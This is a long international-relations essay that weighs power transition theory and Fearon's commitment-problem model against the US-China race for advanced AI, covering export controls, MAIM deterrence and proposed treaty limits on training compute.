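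Because leading states rarely overtake each other, later researchers widened the search to regional rivals and smaller countries. J. Patrick Rhamey of the Virginia Military Institute writes in the roundtable that these studies consistently confirm that parity makes war more likely. He also cites a 2003 study by Douglas Lemke, which found that dominant states seldom strike first to stop a challenger. Chan replies that many such studies cover minor powers, or clashes that fell short of war, and so do not test a claim about who leads the world. The studies are also difficult to use in support of Allison because they concern parity rather than rapid change, and two countries can be equally strong for a century without either one rising.

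Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino examined the major powers in *Lost in transition* (2009) and found little support for any of the theory's main predictions. They argue that Europe and the wider world have almost never had a single state strong enough to run the system for its own benefit over a long period, and that power transitions are "remarkably rare".

They also think the theory often reverses cause and effect. Chan reports their argument that some states rose because war or collapse had removed the Spanish, Ottoman or Austro-Hungarian empire above them. The two world wars similarly exhausted Europe and helped make the United States the dominant power. Washington Monthly (2016) describes separate research by Lebow, in which rising powers such as Prussia, Japan and the United States wanted to be accepted as great powers, and the leading powers usually tried to include them.

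These findings weaken the claim that challengers attack the leading power to rewrite the world's rules. They do less to weaken the simpler claim that rapid shifts in the balance of power make states nervous, because a shift caused by one war can still help cause the next.

### The record in East Asia

Fifteen of Allison's sixteen rivalries included at least one European power. The Belfer Center explains that it followed historians' convention of dating the modern system of states to late fifteenth-century Europe. Ma and Kang, in *Beyond Power Transitions*, think this leaves out the history most relevant to China. They examine the rise and fall of East Asian powers over 1,500 years.

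Critics of the pattern point to dangers inside states more than between them. According to Illinois Tech's *U.S.-China Power Transitions and Competition*, most changes of regime in China came from internal rebellion. David Kang told ChinaTalk that East Asian countries fought, sometimes fiercely, but that violent power transitions and territorial grabs were not the norm, unlike in Europe. If he is right, Allison may have mistaken a European pattern for a general one.

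Yuan-kang Wang's work gives a less peaceful picture of imperial China. According to Chan's summary in the roundtable, Wang found that Song and Ming rulers practiced power politics and expanded where they could. Allison's list also includes Japan's rise against China and Russia, which led to two wars between 1894 and 1905.

Organski expected trouble only when a challenger approached the leader's strength, so long periods of peace under a dominant China would not contradict him. To refute him, Ma and Kang would need cases in which East Asian rivals reached equal strength and stayed at peace. The history they describe is strong evidence against a universal law, but it is harder to apply to a rivalry with the United States, which never belonged to the old East Asian order.

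### Powers that have peaked

Michael Beckley of Tufts University accepts that ambitious powers start terrible wars, but he thinks Allison is wrong about when in their rise they do so. While a country is growing quickly, it profits from the existing order and has good reason to wait. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, Beckley (2023) examines the past 150 years and finds that the most dangerous countries were those whose long booms had slowed but not yet stopped. Rapid growth had given them the means to challenge the order, and the slowdown pushed them to use force or pressure to revive their rise.

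Brands and Beckley (2021), in *China Is a Declining Power*, apply the idea to Germany in 1914, Japan in 1941 and China today. They believe China's relative power is close to its height. Beckley, in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, reports that China's growth rate fell by half in a decade and blames debt, aging, foreign protectionism and dwindling resources. He says earlier powers in this position became more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad.

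A precursor to this argument is Doran's power cycle theory, which places the danger at the points where a state's relative power changes course. P2P Foundation's *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies* describes an early test in which wars were most likely to spread when a state's growth abruptly sped up or slowed down, rather than when its power was at its highest or lowest. The reviewer distrusted the result because parts of the method seemed improvised.

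One reply is that nobody can identify a peak until well afterwards. GZERO Media's *Has China's power peaked?* points out that writers have announced China's decline every few years for decades and have so far been wrong. Allison's defenders can also claim some of Beckley's cases. Germany in 1914 was gaining on Britain but feared that Russia would overtake it, so it could fit either theory, depending on whether one compares it with Britain or Russia. Beckley's sample must also be small, since few great powers have risen and slowed in 150 years.

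The disagreement matters for an agreement on technology because a country that expects to fall behind might welcome a cap that would put off a country still expecting to rise. But if the first country's leaders doubt that a rival will keep the bargain once the rival is stronger, they may prefer to act while they can. In April 2026 Tufts Now (2026) reported that Beckley's thinking had shifted again, towards a world in which the leading powers are all stagnating. Such a world might have no rising power, which the Thucydides trap requires.

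### What survives

The critics have shown that the case file cannot support an estimate of the probability of war between the United States and China, but they have not shown that power shifts are harmless. Levy points out that great powers have fought without a transition and have gone through transitions without fighting, so a transition is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. A transition could still raise the risk of war, just as smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer without being necessary or sufficient for it.

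Researchers do not know how much a power shift raises the risk of war. The tests that support a link mostly examine parity and include many lesser powers, while the study closest to Allison's subject found little support for the older theory. The most defensible view is that a large shift can make an existing quarrel more dangerous, and that how much more dangerous depends on what else divides the two countries. Chan concedes that a transition is especially dangerous when it coincides with an arms race, a long rivalry, opposing alliances and a shared neighborhood. The United States and China have the first three but not the fourth, because an ocean separates their homelands.

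On this view, an agreement on technology could reduce the danger without stopping China's rise, because it would slow the arms race that makes the rise more threatening. The agreement would not change the alliances or the dispute over Taiwan. The statistics also don't explain why two governments that can see a shift coming, and know how damaging a war would be, would fail to reach a bargain. Power transition theory does little to explain this because, as Levy notes, it has no theory of how states bargain. Its researchers have mostly tested whether power shifts lead to war and paid less attention to how.

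## The case that shifting power makes promises unreliable

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two governments that can both foresee a ruinous war sometimes fail to agree on something better. His answer, which has shaped most later work on power shifts, is that a rising power may sincerely want a deal today but can't bind itself to keep the deal once it is stronger.

### Why some bargain should beat war

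Even the winner of a war loses something. Fearon illustrates this with two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split or fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player on average, so both do better with any split that leaves each of them more than $30. Such splits exist because fighting would waste $40.

The same reasoning applies when one side is stronger. Suppose the rising power would win a war with probability p. Both sides prefer peace if the rising power's share of the stake is greater than p minus its own war costs and smaller than p plus its rival's war costs. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists as long as war is costly, leaders don't enjoy gambling and the two sides can divide what they are quarreling over. A power shift moves the range but doesn't close it, so a shift alone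 can't explain why two governments fight.

Fearon finds two main reasons why governments miss such a deal. One is that each side sometimes hides or exaggerates its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, many Russians badly underrated the Japanese military. Japan couldn't correct them, because Russia had no reason to believe Japan's boasts, and revealing its plans would have made winning harder.

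The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this explains wars that secrecy can't. In the 1930s, Britain and France were unsure what Hitler wanted and made repeated concessions. Britain went to war after learning more about him and concluding that nothing it was willing to give would satisfy him.

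### When the declining power attacks

A rising power that is still weak could promise its rival generous terms forever, but once it has grown stronger, the rival will be too weak to insist on them and the rising power will ask for more. The rival can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight while its chances are good. War can start this way even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. Fearon adds that the declining power need not expect an attack, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, for example, American leaders worried about the leverage Iraq would gain over the price of oil, not about an invasion of the United States.

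A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how large a shift in power must be to cause war. Two powers divide a stake worth 1 in every period, without end. Each values the next period's stake at d times the present one, where the discount factor d is a little below 1, so all the stakes together are worth 1/(1 − d) today. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. The rising power would win with probability p1 in the first period and with a higher probability, p2, in every later one. War costs the declining power c.

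If the declining power attacks at once, it can expect

(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c.

If it waits, the rising power will leave it only just enough in later periods to make fighting pointless. From the second period on, that is worth (1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c. The most the rising power can add today is the whole of the first period's stake, which is 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d × [(1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c].

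The declining power attacks if attacking is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both amounts by (1 − d) and canceling what they share gives the condition for war:

d × p2 − p1 > (1 − d)² × c.

The left side grows with the shift in power, and the right side grows with the cost of war. The condition holds only if the declining power's value for fighting later is zero or higher. If that value is negative, the rising power can take the entire stake without a fight, so waiting gives the declining power only the 1 it receives in the first period.

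### A worked example

Suppose d is 0.9, which makes the whole stake worth 10, and the rising power's chance of winning grows from 0.3 to 0.5. If each side loses 2 by fighting, attacking at once is worth 7 − 2 = 5 to the declining power. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (5 − 2) = 3.7, so it attacks.

This leaves both sides worse off. If the declining power kept 60 percent of the stake in every period, it would have 6 instead of 5, and the rising power would have 4 instead of 1. But from the second period on, the rising power could demand 70 percent, because the declining power could then get only 3 out of 10 by fighting. The declining power knows this, so it doesn't believe the promise of 60 percent.

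Under the formula, a war cost of 15 would prevent the attack. But the formula stops applying once the cost passes 5, because the value of a later war to the declining power turns negative. Above that level, the declining power compares 7 − c with 1, so only a war cost of at least 6, more than half of everything at stake, prevents an attack.

An agreement that limits the technology behind the shift would lower p2:

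| Rising power's later chance of winning | War cost needed to prevent attack |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (no agreement) | 6 |
| 0.40 | 6 |
| 0.38 | 4.2 |
| 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 0.33 | None |

If a limit holds p2 to 0.35, a war cost of 1.5 is enough to deter the declining power from attacking. At 0.33, it has no motive to attack even at a war cost of zero. But a limit that halves the shift, from 20 percentage points to 10, makes no difference in this example. A weak cap could therefore demand major sacrifices from both sides without reducing the danger of war.

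The speed of a power shift matters as much as its size. If the rising power's chance of winning a war grew from 0.3 to 0.5 in five equal steps, one per period, a war cost of 0.6 would be enough to keep the peace. At each step the declining power would lose little by waiting, and the rising power could make up that loss out of the current stake. An agreement that only slowed a technology might therefore still reduce the danger of war.

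The danger also depends on who sets the terms. In Fearon's version, the rising power makes every demand and keeps all the gains from avoiding war. In one of Powell's models, the declining power makes the offers, and war destroys a share of the stake. With the same odds and discount factor, a war that destroyed about 13 percent of the stake would be enough to prevent an attack. That is an expected loss of about 0.9 for the declining power, compared with the 6 needed in Fearon's version. The model is therefore more useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk of war than for estimating the risk of a real one.

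### The theory and past wars

Powell shows that the same logic covers several situations that historians usually treat separately. War follows when what each side could secure by force shifts by more, from one period to the next, than peace would save. Economic growth can cause such a shift, and so can the decision not to strike first. Fearon compares the second case to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to walk away, because each would shoot the other in the back if he could do it safely.

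Fearon's main example is Germany's fear of Russia in 1914. Russia might have wanted to ease that fear by promising not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have pressed harder anyway, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon considers such a promise "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He thinks the fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, but he doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself, since Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

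Other wars fit these models less well. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that the models imply a rising power should never start a war, because its position improves if it waits, but they count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as rising states that did. Beckley would answer that such powers fear they have peaked, which puts them in the position of the declining power in Fearon's model.

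Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that the standard versions of the commitment problem don't explain why peace returns, which the historian Geoffrey Blainey said a theory of war should also do. In the simple model, a single war settles the division forever. Real defeats are seldom so final. A country that bombed a rival's laboratories might face the same rival again in ten years, which makes preventive war less attractive than the formula implies.

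### A limit is itself a promise

Fearon points out that a rising power may have good reason to limit its own new strength, because doing so can save it from attack. On this view, arms control can serve the rising power as well as the one it threatens. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to do something similar by letting their rivals make matching gains.

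But the limit is itself a promise, and no court can enforce it, just as no court can enforce a promise of generous terms. If the rising power agrees to hold p2 to 0.35, it will still want the extra strength and better terms that come with 0.5.

The rising power would break a promise of good terms after it had become stronger, when its rival could do little about it. To break a cap, it must first build what the cap forbids, while its rival is still strong. If the rival sees the violation early enough, it can resume its own program or threaten force while its chance of winning a war is still close to 70 percent. A cap can therefore hold where a promise of good terms would not, if cheating is visible and breakout is slow. Whether the threat of retaliation is then enough depends on how fast the rival can act.

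Making a concession may also shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland that Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Letting a rival buy computing chips is a similar concession because it gives the rival a means of becoming stronger.

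Powell finds that such concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly, and that the danger comes from sudden jumps. If a war would destroy a fifth of the stake, one concession would have to raise the rival's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make fighting certain. Trading away advanced chips a few at a time might be safe if military power grows smoothly with computing power, but not if there is a threshold beyond which a country pulls far ahead.

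A limit can also help when power isn't shifting. Being ready for war is expensive, and a government may prefer fighting once to paying for deterrence indefinitely. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the permanent cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into some kind of dictatorship. Powell shows that at least one side will prefer war if fighting costs less than defending the status quo. Two powers that cut their military spending together would weaken this motive.

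### Hidden programs

The argument so far assumes that both sides can see the power shift coming. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied what happens when a state chooses whether to arm and its rival may not notice. If the rival can see the arms program clearly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from starting it, and there is peace. If the state can hide the program, it may be tempted to reveal its new strength only when the program is finished.

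A state that suspects its rival of secretly arming may attack on ambiguous evidence, and can end up fighting a state that was not arming at all. Debs and Monteiro argue that such mistaken wars are more likely when preventive war is more effective. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which uncovered no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programs.

Verification therefore also protects the inspected state, which can use it to show that it has nothing to hide. Verification is harder with AI than it was with missiles, because a government may not know how capable a rival's best unreleased system is, and the rival may be unwilling to demonstrate it. A country that proved it could break into an enemy's networks would show the enemy which vulnerabilities to fix, much as Japan would have helped Russia prepare its defenses by explaining its war plans.

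### What nuclear weapons change

In the worked example, no power shift is large enough to make the declining power attack once war costs it 6 out of a possible 10. A nuclear war between the United States and China would harm each country far more than winning could benefit it. On this reasoning, nuclear weapons remove the motive for an open preventive war by making c, the cost of war, very large.

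The simple model then implies, oddly, that a declining power should surrender the whole stake if war would do it more harm than good. Fearon's later work explains why nuclear powers don't have to. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he compares conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. A side with a smaller army can win the auction if it cares more about the stake. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

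Nuclear weapons weaken the motive for preventive war by making war more destructive and by making a lead in wealth or conventional arms less useful for extracting concessions. Both effects depend on each side being able to strike back after an attack, so AI would weaken them if it could take that ability away.

Fearon doubts that AI would let a state destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. An attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could realistically test. The defender could add decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Even a near-perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. Russia seems to have developed its Poseidon nuclear torpedo partly in response to American missile defenses. Fearon admits that AI might weaken existing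 deterrents for a time, and that the race to restore them could be dangerous and expensive.

His argument is strongest against the idea of a safe, planned first strike, and weaker as a reason to rule out attacks that no government would answer with nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same collection, lists cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers among the ways to set back a rival's AI program. Such attacks can require few resources and be hard to trace, so their c may be small. Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Nuclear weapons may therefore deter a preventive war but not the smaller attacks that could lead to one.

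### Whether an approaching lead in AI could provoke attack

The feared power shift would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. The United States might develop AGI first, which would reverse the usual roles in the Thucydides trap. In Fearon's model, the side that expects to grow relatively weaker has a motive to attack, and in AI that side could be China.

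*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops it. A leader in superintelligence might gain an overwhelming advantage within months, and nothing would then force it to keep its earlier promises. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, warns that a state may feel it must strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

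RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), however, examined three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One possible reason, based on Fearon's model, is that a state that already has AGI may expect to win with few losses, while a state trying to stop a rival from getting it faces an opponent that can still retaliate on equal terms.

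The newsletter Import AI quotes four variables from the RAND study: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether they think conflict is inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to terms in Fearon's model. The fourth suggests that belief in the Thucydides trap could itself make an attack more likely. According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first country.

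AI might not shift power so abruptly. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armies adapt to each other in ways that would keep even a perfect intelligence from winning easily. Fearon adds that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Mueller assumed in 2025 that AGI would not appear before the 2030s and would then take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. But Brundage expected that by 2027 AI could do most economically valuable computer work. Even if Brundage is right about the technology, slow adoption would spread the power shift over more periods, which made peace much easier to keep in the worked example.

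A slower shift also gives a rival more time to act. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, China would likely notice and respond if the leap to superintelligence took months or years. It could attack, but it could also speed up its own program or demand talks.

China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders might let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and count on putting them to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could control a system built by a private laboratory. In either case, they would expect to lose less power than in the alarming scenarios.

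The disagreement is largely about the size and speed of a shift that has not happened, so past wars can't settle it. Mueller's most useful point is that leaders will act on what they believe about AI. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is months from an unbeatable advantage has the same motive to attack as one that is correct. Leaders who share Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence have much less reason to attack, but also less reason to accept an expensive cap.

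Governments can reduce the motive to attack without relying on each other's promises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter rapidly changing AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches AGI first. A country confident of surviving a rival's lead has less to gain by attacking, and a resilient industry is a less tempting target. Mueller acknowledges in an earlier chapter that most of the cost of such defenses comes at the start, and that an attacker can look for whatever they have left exposed.

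## The cases for staying ahead, deterring and agreeing on AI

A government that expects AI to cause the kind of sudden power shift Fearon describes can try to be the side that gains from it, threaten to disrupt a rival's attempt to do the same, or negotiate a limit on the technology.

### Staying ahead and bargaining from strength

The Trump administration chose the first course, staying ahead, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *Winning the Race*, as the plan is titled, argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It called for cutting regulation, building data centers and power supplies faster, exporting American AI to allies and tightening controls on advanced chips. A commission that advises Congress on China had gone further in 2024, recommending a program to acquire AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project,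 which built the first atomic bomb. Trump summarized the case for staying ahead as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

The policy assumes that an early lead can become a lasting one. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can help make better ones (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*). On this view, the United States can't risk coming second, and it has the means to stay first.

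Those means are mostly chips and money. Cai Cuihong (2025), in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?"), cites a Federal Reserve report according to which the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14 percent. Cai, who studies international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai, adds that the United States and its allies control over 90 percent of the supply of advanced chipmaking equipment. American private investment in AI in 2024 was nearly twelve times China's.

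Export controls are meant to preserve this advantage. In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had once tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department largely cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.

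In terms of the worked example, export controls limit a rising power's chance of winning a later war, as a treaty cap would. Much of their appeal is that they don't depend on China keeping its word. But because they restrict only China, they add to the shift in power that Beijing fears even as they reduce the one that Washington fears.

Washington has not applied its chip export controls consistently. Some officials and chip companies argue that it is better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. By May 2026 the US government had approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but none had arrived, partly because Chinese firms were slow to buy, according to *How A.I. Was the Elephant in the Room at the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). China's internet regulator had told companies the previous year not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. Congress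 opposed selling China anything more advanced, and NCAFP (2026), an American foreign policy organization, counted many new bills to close loopholes. Cai writes that the controls increased China's fear of strangulation and that Huawei developed its own AI processors after it was cut off. The controls may therefore provide less leverage the longer they last.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, estimated in April 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States. In late 2026 the best models that anyone could download were Chinese, and they still trailed the leading American models by some months. Comparisons of released models may understate the American lead, because the top laboratories keep stronger systems to themselves. But a rival could erase a lead by stealing a model.

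A lead of a few months could be decisive if AI systems take over AI research and progress suddenly speeds up, but it matters little if AI spreads slowly through factories and armies. The case for racing is therefore strongest if progress suddenly speeds up, which is also when a rival has the most reason to strike first, according to the RAND study of preventive attack.

**Bargaining from strength.** Some advocates of American leadership in AI would use the lead to get a deal with China. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a column from the time of the May 2026 summit, notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named two dangers for the leaders to discuss, weaponization and runaway AI. The columnist had recently reminded a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart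 replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." An official who draws that lesson from the Cold War may see an offer made from strength as a way to lock in China's inferiority.

Others doubt that talks can achieve much. In Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety*, fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, made predictions before the September 2026 summit. Kevin Allison expected at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for more talks, because Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party. Elly Rostoum said that the United States and China had agreed in the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other, but that the deal was "pretty much gone". James Lewis thought Washington would want to follow up on China's earlier commitments, none of which had produced much. If they are right, the United States would be giving up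 a real lead in exchange for promises.

**The case against racing.** Rendall and his coauthors describe three dangers of an AI race. The United States might lose. The race might cause a war by automating military decisions and making the balance of power hard to judge. And people might lose control of AI far more intelligent than they are, and then it would hardly matter who had built it. Competition makes this last danger worse because each side has a reason to cut corners on safety.

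Supporters of staying ahead can reply that an American pause would not remove any of these dangers, since Chinese companies would soon catch up, and that a leader can use some of its lead to work on safety. The first point is a strong argument against the United States halting alone. But Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve safety both alone and with others, and they argue that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If so, American talk of winning could prompt China to start racing.

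Brookings' *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump* (2026) is less reassuring. It describes Chinese leaders who regard competition as permanent and are buying time to prepare for it. Neither picture implies a sprint to a finish. Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, and researchers at RAND think a country that loses the sprint could still pull ahead later if it withstands disruption from AI better. Staying level with China as insurance against falling behind is easier to defend than hoping to win permanently.

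### Deterring a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that tried to win the AI race outright would provoke its rivals into stopping it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They reject an American Manhattan Project for AI because they expect China to respond. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, since armed forces want some of the capabilities it would ban and neither side could be sure the other had stopped. They think leaving AI companies alone ignores the danger to national security.

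They call their alternative mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each power threatens to disable any project by which a rival could gain sole control of superintelligence. The argument has four steps:

1. A state with the only superintelligence could overwhelm every other state, or lose control of it and endanger them all.
2. Its rivals would therefore rather disrupt the project than let it finish.
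3. They could do so, because advanced AI depends on huge data centers that are hard to hide and protect.
4. A government that expects disruption gains little by making the attempt, so it develops AI at a pace its rivals will tolerate.

The arrangement would be stable as long as both sides' projects stayed visible and vulnerable. A declining power wouldn't need to rely on a rising power's promises, because it could still stop the shift in power on its own, ideally by means far short of war.

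Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has harmed it, whereas under mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, it retaliates afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. They conclude that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by whether a victim could retaliate or identify its attacker, because expecting to lose its AI project can be enough to deter a government.

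Hendrycks and Khoja also describe how states could keep the arrangement from leading to war. Governments would tell each other which projects they found intolerable, respond mildly at first and add inspections over time. They would avoid fortifying their own AI projects so heavily that a rival concluded it had to act at once. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to remain competitive.

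**Red lines.** Everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would justify an attack, and warn that a country could approach superintelligence so gradually that its rival never found the moment to respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also finds the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence.)

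Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people, is a clear enough red line. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also point out that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly where that line is.

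The comparison with a national blackout only partly supports the argument, because a blackout is obvious once it happens, whereas companies can hand research over to AI one task at a time. Rendall and colleagues already see early signs of this in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers. A rival would have to decide when AI had gone from assisting with research to doing it autonomously.

**Visibility.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't reliably observe each other's progress. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly argues that a great power might not identify the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence services already spy on foreign AI projects and that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. Poor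 visibility does make any race dangerous, but that doesn't make MAIM a reliable deterrent. A government that can't see its rival's progress may act too late, or may attack a harmless project, as in the mistaken preventive wars that Debs and Monteiro describe.

**Escalation.** Michael Mazarr of RAND objects that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other with near-paranoid intensity. A smaller attack is risky too. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that if AI projects became resistant to sabotage, only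 the threat of missile strikes would remain.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race causes most of this danger. They regard a state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor, and argue that a series of small, clearly signaled responses is safer than an unplanned attack in a panic. This is plausible if both governments see it that way, but a government that regards its data centers as ordinary civilian property would see the first act of sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

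In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the arguments about MAIM, Oscar Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if it does, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent, or 39 percent if each estimate is ten points higher and 15 percent if each is ten points lower. This is only the chance of a substantial delay, and Delaney treats whether the standoff could last for years as a further question.

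Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programs. He would back this with better intelligence, continued investment and defenses that let a country withstand whatever its rival builds. He thinks nuclear peace came from each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, and that MAIM reverses this by making first strikes routine. His plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, because a promise not to attack would be hard to keep if it arrived suddenly.

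Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a way to reach agreement. They argue that wary rivals won't accept a halt unless they can detect violations and stop them, and that a government exposed to sabotage has a reason to open its projects to inspection.

### Agreeing on limits

MIRI has drafted the most detailed agreement of this kind, though for a different reason. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) fear above all that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. They consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country and sit on its executive council.

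The draft limits training by the number of operations:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Coalition must approve and monitor |
| Fewer than 10²² | No restriction |

These limits are strict enough that no one could train another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to house their chips in a monitored facility.

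The coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. This is the most contentious part of the plan, but the cap would not hold for long without it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ operations would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) later estimated an annual gain of about sixfold, which would cut this to nine months. A single discovery could have a similar effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered roughly two years of progress at once.

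Under the MIRI plan, a country that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions and finally action to disrupt its project. This last step is much the same threat as in MAIM, but the governments would have agreed beforehand what justifies it, and inspectors would supply the evidence.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and his coauthors would lift it only after researchers had reliably solved AI control problems for years and governments had dealt with misuse. They accept that the halt would have serious drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, inspections could leak secrets, governments might abuse their new surveillance powers, and the United States would give up its lead. They answer that racing is worse on most of these counts, since a company that controlled superintelligence could put unprecedented power in the hands of a few people.

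MIRI's team concedes that neither government is worried enough to sign such an agreement. The team expects leaders to change their minds once they understand the risk, and proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that require little of either government. It also argues against waiting, because chips are spreading and secret facilities may follow.

Starting small is sensible, but governments may still lack a motive to agree. Two governments could both believe superintelligence is dangerous and still disagree about how dangerous it is, or each could trust itself to handle the technology better than the other. The plan also needs more than two members. MIRI's team estimates that if the United States halted alone, China would catch up in about six months, and that if both halted, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

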